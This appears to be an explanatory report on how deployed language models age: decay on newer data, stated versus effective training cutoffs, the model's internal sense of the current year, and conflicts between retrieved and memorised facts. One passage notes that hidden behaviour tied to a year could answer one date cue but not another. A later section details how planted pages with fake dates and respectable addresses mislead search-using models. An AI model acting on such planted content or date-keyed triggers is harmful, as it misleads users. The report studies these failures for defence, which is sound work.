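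All these task results come from small models fine-tuned for one purpose. People mostly use today's general-purpose models by writing instructions, without labelled examples from a particular year, so these losses may differ in size for them.

### Released models on news and forecasts

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, measured how well open general-purpose models predicted new text after the models' release. They divided the total loss by the number of characters to compare models with different vocabularies. Predictions got worse with later dates on BBC news but stayed about the same on new Wikipedia articles. A new Wikipedia article can describe events from centuries ago, and when GPT-4o classified about 500 passages from each source, it labelled 98% of the Wikipedia passages as historical and 92% of the BBC passages as recent.

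Scientific preprints became much easier to predict around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people had begun to write more like language models. If so, changes in how people write can improve a fixed model's predictions as well as worsen them.

They also tested models on questions from a forecasting website, such as what a president's approval rating would be on a given day. GPT-4's November 2023 version answered 66% correctly when the questions dated from before its release. In the five two-month periods after that, it scored 45%, 39%, 36%, 47% and 43%. Its accuracy seems to have dropped once and then fluctuated, with no steady decline. GPT-4o fell from 62% on questions from before its release to 39% on questions from July and August 2024, two or three months after it. Both models' final scores were 23 points below their pre-release scores, although GPT-4 had been out much longer.

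A steady decay with age would not produce that pattern. A more likely explanation is that the training data contained the answers to many older questions, but the models had to forecast the answers to later ones. The questions also differed between periods and may have become harder.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to decline faster, but a stronger model also has more correct answers to lose. Llama 2 7B, a small model, scored 27% before release and 24% in the last period, so its score was fairly stable but low throughout.

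### A separate model for each year of the web

Thomas and colleagues separated distance in time from the difficulty of each year's text. They used three public collections of web pages that begin in 2013 and, for each year of each collection, trained a new model of 411 million parameters on about 8.2 billion tokens. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss of a model trained on year $s$ and tested on year $t$, the excess loss is

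$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t).$$

Text from some years is harder to predict than text from others. Subtracting $L(t,t)$, the loss of a model trained on text from the test year, removes this effect.

In all three collections, excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were adjacent, and it grew smoothly as the gap between them widened. It grew faster when the training year came before the test year than when it came after. This makes sense, because people keep writing about old events but can't write about events that haven't happened yet. Deployed models face the harder direction, since they learn from past text and receive future inputs.

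Commercial models train on many years of data at once, so these experiments show the direction of the effect better than its size. Even the direction can change with the task, as it did for the two GPT-5.6 models mentioned earlier. Without web access or other tools, both did worse on later items in SCIDOCA, which asks a model to match a scientific paper's citations to the cited papers. Both did better on later items in StreamingQA, which asks questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020.

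Both trends could have causes other than the models' training dates. All the articles in StreamingQA appeared more than five years before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, so the improvement isn't evidence of how the models handle events after their training. In SCIDOCA, a model chooses among the papers the source paper cites, so later items would be harder for any model if reference lists grew longer over the years.

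### Old test scores as forecasts

An operator wants to know how well an old score predicts the next one, even if nobody knows why scores change with date. Thomas and colleagues studied this by testing 13 open models on 12 dated datasets, which covered subjects including law, medicine, patents, finance and computer security. They ran six of the models both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode, making 19 variants in all.

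Researchers used each past score as a forecast of a later one and recorded the error. The errors grew steadily with evaluation age, the time between the data behind a test result and the period for which someone uses that result. They grew over lags of one to eight years and, when measured monthly, over lags of one to 48 months, without any sudden jump. Large errors grew most, with the 90th-percentile error rising by 2.5 points over the 48 months.

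Benchmarks usually pool items from many years into one score, which poorly predicts a model's score on newer items when scores follow a trend. If a model scores 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58 on items from five successive years and then 60 on items from the next year, the average of the first five scores is off by six points, while the latest of them is off by only two. Thomas and colleagues compared the pooled average with the latest score and with several forecasting methods, including Chronos-2, a general-purpose model for predicting series of numbers. The table gives average errors in points on a 100-point scale. The last column covers LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that they analysed separately.

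| Forecast | Next year, 12 datasets | Next month, 10 datasets | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Using only the latest score cuts the error by about a third (about one point) on the yearly datasets and about a fifth (about half a point) on the monthly ones. On LiveCodeBench the gain is seven points, which could easily change a decision about whether a model is good enough. Exponential smoothing averages past scores but gives recent ones more weight. It does better than the latest score alone on the monthly datasets, probably because a single month's score is noisy.

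Pooling can also preserve an outdated ranking. In one dataset, models name the subject category of a scientific paper from its title. The pooled average ranked Llama 3.1 70B first for all 11 years that the researchers tried to predict, but Qwen3 32B with reasoning was the best model in ten of them.

### Difficulty, contamination and web coverage

The difficulty of test items can change from one period to the next. To see how much this affected the forecasts, Thomas and colleagues split each forecast error into a shared part, which is the average error of all 19 variants, and a remainder specific to one variant. If next month's items are hard for every model, most of the error is in the shared part. After they removed the shared part, using the latest score instead of the pooled average still cut the yearly error by 25.5%, but it cut the monthly error by only 3.3%, compared with 19.8% before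 the removal. Most of the monthly benefit therefore came from changes common to all the models, which suggests that the test items mattered more than the ageing of any one model.

An operator who needs to know next month's error rate should still account for shared changes, because users will experience them, but these changes don't help in choosing between models. At monthly resolution, using the latest score to pick the best model worked worse than using the pooled average, even though the latest score gave better forecasts.

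Contamination, where test items or their answers enter a model's training data, can make performance appear to decline when it hasn't. Older items are more likely to have been in the training data, so a model can do well on them because it has memorised them, and its lower score on new items then looks like ageing. LiveCodeBench includes problems from before some models' training cutoffs, so Thomas and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores on problems that appeared after each model's cutoff. Using the latest score still cut the error by 39%, compared with 45% in the full data, so contamination can't account for most of the benefit.

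Changes in how people collect web pages can also look like changes in the web. Common Crawl, the organisation that gathers the pages, widened its coverage in 2017. That year the number of distinct websites doubled in one of the three collections and tripled in the other two. Text from before and after 2017 therefore differs partly because it comes from a different selection of websites.

AI-written text is another possible cause of change. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on the two collections that extend well past 2022. Its estimates were flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. Four expressions typical of AI writing, including "delve", also became much more frequent after the release. Detectors make mistakes, and people use these expressions too. Web text had been changing long before 2022, so AI writing can explain at most some of the recent change.

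### Why there is no single decay rate

A fixed model's performance on newer inputs drops most when the right answer depends on something that has changed since training and that the input doesn't supply, such as office-holders, new names or the topics that distinguish one political party from another. It drops much less when the input contains the answer, as with questions about a supplied article, or when the subject changes little over time, as with the sentiment of a restaurant review.

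Most products receive some requests about recent events and some about other things, so how much their performance declines depends on the mix. Suppose that over two years a model's failure rate rises by 30 percentage points on requests about recent events and stays the same on everything else. Its overall failure rate then rises by 18 points in a news assistant where such requests make up 60% of traffic, but by 0.6 points in a tool for editing users' own drafts where they make up 2%.

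Performance also doesn't always decline steadily. GPT-4's forecasting accuracy fell once and then fluctuated, and the hate-speech classifiers lost several points within days. An average yearly rate would hide both patterns. There is also no standard formula for converting a rise in perplexity into a rise in errors, because an old model can be bad at predicting the text of new articles and still answer questions about an article correctly when given it to read.

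An operator who wants to know how fast a model's performance declines has to measure it on dated examples from the product's own tasks. The most recent results will usually give a better forecast than an average over many years, although a small recent sample may be too noisy to use alone. How often to collect new results depends on what a test costs and how much harm a missed decline could do.

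## What does a fixed model take the current date to be?

A language model has no clock, so the date has to come from the input. An operator may put it in the system prompt, a tool may return it, or a user may paste in a dated email. If the input contains no date, the model's answer depends on its training data, which always ends before release.

Models are often used long after their training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists October 2023 as OpenAI's stated cutoff for a version of GPT-4o released on 6 August 2024. If a firm used that version for two years from its release, the year would be 2024 for about five months, 2025 for twelve and 2026 for seven. A model that always gave its cutoff year, 2023, as the current year would be wrong every day.

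### Stated and effective cutoffs

A stated cutoff is the date that a developer publishes as the end of a model's training data. An effective cutoff is the date up to which the model shows knowledge of a given subject, and it is often earlier than the stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

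Cheng and colleagues estimated effective cutoffs from perplexity. They collected monthly copies, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles. A model should best predict the version it saw most often in training, so they took the month with the lowest average perplexity as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, had their lowest perplexity on text from around March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on text from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

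The main reason is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. A 2023 collection from Common Crawl includes many versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016, some of them on other websites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. The Pile's developers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times, which outweighed the older versions. Cheng and colleagues found an earlier effective cutoff in a model trained on the Pile without those repeats.

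Old copies also help explain why the effective cutoff depends on the subject. A newspaper usually publishes an article once, and the tested models' perplexity on *New York Times* articles began to rise in early 2020, when their web data ended. People repeatedly revise tax guides, software manuals and lists of office-holders, and the old versions stay online beside the new ones.

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Pęzik and colleagues used a method that needs only the model's answers. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions from news articles, checked them by hand and kept 1,713 about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. A typical question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They also used DeepSeek-V3 to score the tested models' answers from 0 to 2,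 and an algorithm to search for dates when a model's average score dropped abruptly. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Drops in its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
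| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its own training cutoff is unreliable. For example, gpt-oss-120b was off by almost three years. It declined to answer only 32% of questions about events after September 2023 and averaged 0.19 points out of 2, so most of the answers it did give must have been wrong. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after the last drop in its scores.

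Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops went through separate phases of training. But at least eleven of their models, from nine companies, had their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. A better explanation would be that the questions get harder from that date on, or that web data the companies share changed. The last drop is better evidence of when a model's training data ended, although it can come too early if developers trained the model to decline questions about recent events that its data covered.

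### Verb tense and the direct question

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the year that a model takes to be the present in two ways. One uses verb tense. In ordinary English, "In 1960 there" leads to "was" or "were", and "In 2060 there" leads to "will". Let $p_y(\text{past})$ be the probability that the next word after "In $y$ there" is "was" or "were", and let $p_y(\text{future})$ be the probability that it is "is", "are" or "will". The tense-implied year is the first year for which

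$$p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{future}).$$

The researchers ran this test on 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. On average, the tense-implied year was 0.85 years away from the year the pretraining data ended. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, and over half of the remaining error came from one model, whose answer of January 2029 was five years too late.

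Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method missed the end of the training data by an average of 2.71 years for the same models. The comparison is slightly unfair because the method estimates which version of Wikipedia a model matches best. An estimate of 2019 can be correct for Wikipedia even if the training data as a whole ended in 2023.

The other method is to ask the model directly. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" and averaged the answers to get the declared year. They studied it mainly in OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training data is public. After pretraining, the one-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent answers that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. The next step was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good replies. After fine-tuning, every prompt produced 2023,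 and the average probability of the chosen year had risen from 6% to 60%.

The tense-implied year and the declared year come from different parts of training. OLMo 2's developers pretrained it in two stages on different collections of text, and its tense-implied year rose by two years from the first stage to the second, going from 2021 to 2023 in the one-billion-parameter version. Counting the verbs that followed "In [year] there" in each collection gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The declared year depended on the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers removed every example that contained a year, the model consistently answered 2021. When they instead shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the declared year moved by almost exactly that amount.

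The models' knowledge of recent facts was a much worse guide to the date than their verb tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The training data ran to December 2023, but the base models gave the answer that was correct in 2023 for only 4% of prompts. They gave an outdated answer for 81% and made one up for the rest. Fine-tuned versions declined to answer 54% of the prompts and gave the 2023 answer for 25%. A model can use the right tense for 2023 and still name the winners and office-holders of earlier years.

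### Tracing the two years inside the model

To see how a model chooses the tense, the researchers ran the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on two prompts with different years. They copied a small part of the activations (the intermediate values of the computation) from one run into the other and checked whether the predicted tense changed to match the copied year.

Copying a single learned direction, in effect one number, between prompts at the last token of the year usually produced the expected tense, in any of layers 4 to 22. Copying a random direction did so in only 14% of cases, the share in which both prompts called for the same tense anyway. The model seems to look up the tense that goes with a year much as it looks up a fact about a person or a place.

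For the direct question, the researchers set parts of the computation to zero and measured how much this changed the predicted year. The parts that mattered varied with the wording of the question. The most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time. When the researchers applied the same method to verb tense, they found that the tokens of the year itself were the most influential.

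This evidence comes from one model and four wordings of the direct question, and a common mechanism may exist that wasn't found. Attempts to change the two years give stronger evidence that the years are separate.

### Changing one year without the other

The simplest way to change the date a model assumes is to state one in its prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the small OLMo 2 model with a system prompt that gave the year as 2023, then tested it with prompts giving each year from 1900 to 2250. The model's declared year matched the prompt in 94.6% of the 351 cases. The year implied by its verb tenses matched in only six cases (1.7%) and always fell between 2019 and 2030. When the model was fine-tuned without a system prompt, its declared year matched in only 50.7% of cases.

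Results varied widely across nine other models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. When told the year, the models correctly gave it as the current year in 23% to 100% of cases and used verb tenses that implied it in 0.3% to 53.3%. The largest Qwen model scored highest on both measures. The 1.7% figure is therefore near the bottom of the range, but no model that reliably gave the stated year also reliably changed tense to match.

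The researchers also looked at tense in eight versions of the small model that they had fine-tuned on shifted years, with targets from 1988 to 2223. The declared year was always within a year of the target, but the tense-implied year matched the target only for 2029. The versions aimed at 2041 and 2058 reached 2040 and 2050, so counting only exact matches slightly understates the effect. For all four versions aimed at past years, the tense-implied year stayed at 2020.

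Editing the weights directly could move either the year implied by the model's verb tense or the year it declared toward a target, but not both at once. Edits aimed at verb tense brought the implied year within six years of all eight targets, while the declared year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the declared year matched every target, while the implied year stayed between 2020 and 2023.

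These models therefore have no single internal "now" that an operator can reset by stating the date. A model told that it is 2027 might date a letter correctly and then refer to 2025 as the future ("In 2025 there will be"). Any other behaviour that depends on the date, including hidden behaviour tied to a particular year, might also respond to one cue but not to another.

The tense test doesn't show that a model will fail 98% of practical tasks that involve the date, because it scores one word in a short fragment. The study did not test tasks such as working out someone's age or the days left before a deadline, where a model can use the date in the prompt. Most of the study's target years were also decades or centuries away, whereas a deployed model usually has to move its assumed date forward by a few years. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the small model's tense-implied year was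 also 2029.

### Date errors in practice

The documented errors are mostly individual reports. They show what can go wrong but not how often.

Some models have denied real recent events. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 without an internet connection. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model, whose training data ran only through 2024, accused him of trickery when he told it the year. It accepted the date once it could search the web.

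In January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an editor at *Wired* asked several chatbots about the capture. Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity also denied the capture, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not. All of these chatbots depend on models with old training data, so the difference was probably whether their software found current news. A few hours later, Marcus could no longer reproduce ChatGPT's error.

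A model may not treat the date in its prompt as real, even when it also has search results. The February 2026 post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on questions about current events. The reasoning described accurate search results as "almost certainly simulated" and treated the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as a further sign of a test. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main problem was wasted computation.

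Models also misdate documents. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user described sharing a security camera picture and being told that its year was wrong. Another found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in Google's consumer app but a date in May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. A third user attributed this difference to the app's extra tools, which would mean that it didn't come from the model's weights.

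Dating an event from its description is hard for a model even when the task doesn't involve the current date. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, Herel, Mikolov and colleagues (2024) put different dates in front of more than 8,000 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and checked which date a model gave the highest probability. The best model, Gemma 2 27B, chose the right year for 55% of the headlines and the exact day for 2%. Random guessing would get about 14% of the years right. Some of the events happened after some models' training data ended, so those models could not have dated them from memory.

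The errors hardest to notice involve rules that have changed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on outdated American standards that allowed higher levels. It did not mention that the European Union had adopted that figure as a limit in February 2024, after the model's training data appears to have ended. The mistake is partly geographic, because the old standards were American and the new limit is European. The reply expressed no doubt and would look wrong only to someone who already knew the new limit, whereas anyone who follows the news can spot a chatbot's denial of a famous event.

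## What happens when retrieved information contradicts what the model learned?

Operators can give a fixed model current information through retrieval. The model's answer then depends on both the retrieved documents and what it learned in training. When the two disagree, the model sometimes gives the old answer even though the new one is in its input.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval usually takes four steps:

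1. The software, or the model itself, turns the user's question into a search query.
2. A search engine compares the query with an index of documents and returns the closest matches.
3. The software places passages from those documents in the prompt, next to the question.
4. The model computes an answer from the whole prompt.

When facts change often, updating a searchable database is much cheaper than retraining a model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Tug-of-War within A Decade* that over 200,000 software vulnerabilities were discovered in a decade, and that more than 30,000 of their records later changed. An operator can replace a database record as soon as it changes, but a model that learned the old record keeps it.

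Retrieval only partly updates a model, because its fixed weights still determine what it searches for, which results it opens and how the retrieved text affects its answer. If the model answers without searching, it can use only its old knowledge.

A model can search the web and still give an outdated answer. Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive on 1 March 2026, after the training cutoff of GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, told Luna that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether the statement "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an outdated article on the site. Searching for Chriss's name may have contributed to the error, since such a search is likely to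 favour old pages.

### Three kinds of conflict

Researchers divide knowledge conflicts into three kinds:

- Context–memory conflict: text in the prompt contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its weights alone. A news report that names Lores conflicts with a memory of Chriss.
- Inter-context conflict: passages in the prompt contradict each other, as when a search returns one page that names Chriss and another that names Lores.
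- Intra-memory conflict: the model learned contradictory things in training. Text from 2022, for instance, names three different people as the British prime minister.

Retrieved pages can also contradict each other for different reasons. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a scheme by Cattan and colleagues that separates outdated information from misinformation. Choosing the newest page resolves a conflict caused by outdated information, but it can fail with misinformation, which can be newer than the truth.

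### Comparing the scores of two answers

We can describe the choice between a memorised answer and one from the prompt as a comparison of two scores. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, write it as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \,\in\, \{a_{\text{mem}},\, a_{\text{ctx}}\}} \log P(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the whole prompt, $a_{\text{mem}}$ is the memorised answer and $a_{\text{ctx}}$ is the answer in the prompt. Each answer's score is the logarithm of its probability, and the answer with the higher score wins. Nothing in this comparison checks which source is newer, unless the model writes out such a check before it answers.

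Suppose that, without any documents, a model gives "Alex Chriss" a probability of 0.60 and "Enrique Lores" a probability of 0.01. The odds are 60 to 1 in favour of Chriss, so a retrieved page has to multiply the odds of Lores against Chriss by more than 60 to make Lores the more probable answer. If the page changes the probabilities to 0.40 for Chriss and 0.30 for Lores, it multiplies those odds by 45, and Chriss is still more probable. If the software samples its answers, about 43% of those that name either man will name Lores.

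These numbers are invented, but Walters and colleagues found a similar pattern inside three open models. They asked the models which club a footballer played for and measured the scores of his old and new clubs at each layer. Every prompt included a short fact sheet that named the old club, and some also included the player's current Wikipedia page. When Qwen3 8B had the page but still answered wrongly, the new club ranked higher at the start of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last layers. The page raised the new club's score even when the answer was wrong, but it lowered the old club's score much less than when the answer was right. Because the fact sheet also named the old club, memory was not the only source of the wrong answer.

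Whether a model gives the retrieved answer or the memorised one depends heavily on details of the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Rewording only the question, from "What is the capital of Poland?" to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by 95 percentage points. Replacing the one-line false statement with a fluent passage made the false answer more probable in all 31 models. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, partly because the smaller ones had never learned some of the facts. A result from one wording is therefore weak evidence of how much a model relies on retrieved text in general.

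### Tasks that need the prompt, memory or both

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested whether the harm from conflict depends on the task. For each of six models, they found questions that it answered the same way under several wordings, while rejecting an alternative answer. They then prepared passages that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

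Conflict between the passage and a model's memory made little difference when models had to copy a sentence from the passage. It hurt performance more when they had to answer in their own words using only the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its memory, although it was instructed to ignore what it had learned.

The same model, GPT-5.2, also changed its answer in response to contradicting passages when the task was to ignore the passage and answer from memory. It gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and only 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Conflict also lowered scores when models had to report both the passage's answer and their own.

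These results help explain why earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether models rely too much on memory or on the prompt. GPT-5.2 did both, depending on the task. Making a model follow its prompt more closely would therefore help with some tasks and hurt others. When Sun, Bai and Dredze added explanations to the plausible passages, models did better at answering from the passage and worse at answering from memory.

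The conflicts in this study came from disputed questions and contradictions within Wikipedia, not specifically from facts that had changed. But the distinction between tasks also applies to an ageing model. A tool that summarises new reports has to follow text that increasingly contradicts the model's memory, while a tool that checks drafts for factual errors without searching relies on that memory as it becomes more outdated.

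Models that grade other models' answers have a similar problem. In a check of 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). It sometimes rejected answers that matched the supplied text because they contradicted what it had learned. An old model used as a grader could also mark correct answers about recent events as wrong.

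### Are changing facts harder to correct?

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that retrieved text had the least effect on models' answers about the kinds of facts that most need updating. They compared 2,500 static facts with 2,495 that they classed as changing over time and 694 that were open to dispute. For the static and changing facts, they took Wikipedia passages, replaced the correct answer with a similar but wrong one, and gave the passages to three models with about seven billion parameters each.

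To measure a passage's effect, they sampled several answers with and without it and grouped the answers by meaning. Their persuasion score is

$$\mathrm{CP} = \frac{1}{RU}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\mathrm{KL}(p_{g_r}, p_{g_u}),$$

where $R$ and $U$ are the numbers of groups without and with the passage, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A higher score means that the passage changed the model's answers more. Static facts had higher scores than changing ones. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a lecture on this and related work, describes how changeable a fact is as the most consistent sign that a passage will have little effect.

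Another study from 2024, MULAN by Fierro and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion. Dey, Ounis and colleagues repeated both studies in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) and found that each result held on its original dataset. On the DynamicQA data, Llama 2 Chat switched to the passage's answer for 72.5% of static facts and 57.7% of changing ones. On the MULAN data, it accepted the altered answer for 52.4% of changing facts and 38.7% of static facts with a single answer.

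The DynamicQA finding is less certain than MULAN's, because Marjanović and colleagues used the number of edits in Wikidata, a public database of facts, to decide which facts change. Of the 2,495 facts in the changing group, 1,369 had only two edits, which could have been corrections or changes of wording. Some questions in that group, such as who directed a film, have answers that don't normally change. But MULAN's result didn't generalise well. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, only the middle one accepted altered answers clearly more often for changing facts. Dey and colleagues consider the question open.

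Both studies also replaced true answers with false ones, so they measured whether models accept contradictions, which isn't quite the same as whether models accept real updates. Augenstein warns that such artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject retrieved text, and that these conflicts are rare in documents from real searches.

### When the newer fact is already in the weights

Sometimes a model gives an outdated answer even though it learned the newer one in training. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied this with 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, including heads of government, chief executives and sports coaches. They tested four open base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a case as a conflict when

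$$P_\theta(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P_\theta(a_{\text{new}} \mid q) \quad\text{and}\quad P_\theta(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg P_\theta(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c),$$

where $q$ is a question such as "Who is the head coach of this team?" and $c$ is a cue such as "As of 2023". In other words, the model favours the old name when the question has no date and the new name when it does. The researchers excluded changes where the model gave the new name too low a probability even with the date, since it may never have learned that name.

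Between 4% and 10% of the remaining changes met this definition, depending on the model. Putting a short date phrase such as "In 2023:" before the question made the newer name more probable than the older one in 61–81% of these cases. Asking for "the current, most up-to-date fact" did so in only 15–42%. The 61–81% figure is partly a result of how the cases were chosen, because the researchers had selected those in which a slightly different date cue favoured the newer name.

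Hossain and colleagues also copied the activations of one layer, at the last token of the prompt, from a run where the question included a date into a run where it didn't. At the most effective layer, this changed the answer in 72–85% of cases. These results suggest that the newer fact was in the weights, but the model didn't retrieve it when the question had no date. In such cases, a model can give a more current answer even without search.

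To correct only these cases, an operator would first have to detect them. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to detect them, but its AUROC was only 0.47–0.66. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen conflict above a randomly chosen non-conflict, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The operator could instead add the date to every question. In the study, a date phrase left the preferred name unchanged in 93–98% of comparison cases without a conflict.

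Adding today's date to a prompt may work less well than adding dates did in the study. The study's dates fell within the newer office-holder's term and mostly within the period covered by training, whereas a deployed model would receive a date after its training cutoff. Models also do not always treat a date in the prompt as the present. The study compared the probabilities that models assigned to two supplied names, and when the models wrote freely, no method consistently produced the newer name.

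### Search-enabled models in 2026

Search helps a great deal with facts that changed after a model was trained. Walters and colleagues collected 225 such facts from sport, finance, medicine and other fields. Without search, Luna answered 23% of open questions correctly. With its own web search, 93.5% of the answers it gave were correct.

Most of the remaining errors in their tests were related to how models read search results. A search first returns short excerpts, and the model can then open the full pages. Luna opened no page in 54% of its searches. For each question, the researchers also gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same search results. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when it opened a page and cited it.

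Some of the weaker models also opened fewer pages, so this comparison doesn't prove that opening pages prevents errors. A second test, which put the right page directly in the prompt, gives better evidence. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find that page among the results, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. With the page in its prompt, it accepted none. The smaller Qwen3 8B still made 8 errors in 49, down from 16, so reading the right page does not always correct a model.

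In 27 of the 33 cases where a model gave an outdated answer to an open question and cited a source, the cited page contradicted the answer. A user who followed the link would usually have found the error, but not in the PayPal case, where the cited article was itself out of date.

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 144 harder questions. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49% to 70%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34% to 65% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26% to 49%. Some of the questions came from a dataset whose writers had revised each question until leading models failed it, so ordinary users would probably see fewer errors.

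Hu and colleagues looked for the cause of each failure by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They checked whether the search had found the necessary information, then reran the model with only the documents that contained the answer, and again with the other search results included. The main problem was that models answered correctly from the right documents alone but went wrong when conflicting ones were present, which better search would not fix by itself.

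### Why trusting retrieved text is not enough

If models always followed retrieved text, outdated memories would matter less, but errors in the text would matter more. A search can return a page that is old, answers a slightly different question or was planted to mislead. Even specialised databases disagree. Zhou and colleagues found that many sources of vulnerability records lagged behind the official ones.

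Hu and colleagues measured the effect of different kinds of misleading pages by controlling which documents were in the prompt. Every prompt contained the information needed to answer, and all conditions with misleading text had a similar amount of it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Misleading pages in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.1 |
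| Outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Outdated and off-target pages | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| The same kinds plus planted pages, web addresses visible | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same kinds plus planted pages, web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

Outdated pages did the least harm, probably because the models could use dates to recognise them. Off-target pages were often newer than the correct ones but answered a different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world. The planted pages were either old articles with new dates or copies of correct pages with false names.

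A rule such as "trust the newest page" would fail on many of these, but the models still relied heavily on surface signs such as dates and web addresses. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the researchers swapped dates between outdated and correct pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped web addresses between planted and correct ones. Someone can therefore mislead a model by putting a recent date and a respectable address on a false page, even when the correct information is also in the prompt.

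Training can make a model favour newer records. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on pairs of old and new vulnerability records and also improved the search. Together, these changes raised the correctness of answers from 0.49 to 0.76. But training produces a new model, which needs its own tests.

Operators can also have a model judge each document's relevance and reliability before answering. When the documents included planted misleading pages and web addresses were visible, this step raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43% to 58%, still below the 71% it reached without misleading pages. The same step lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy from 35% to 20%.

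## How do a model's users and their requests change over time?

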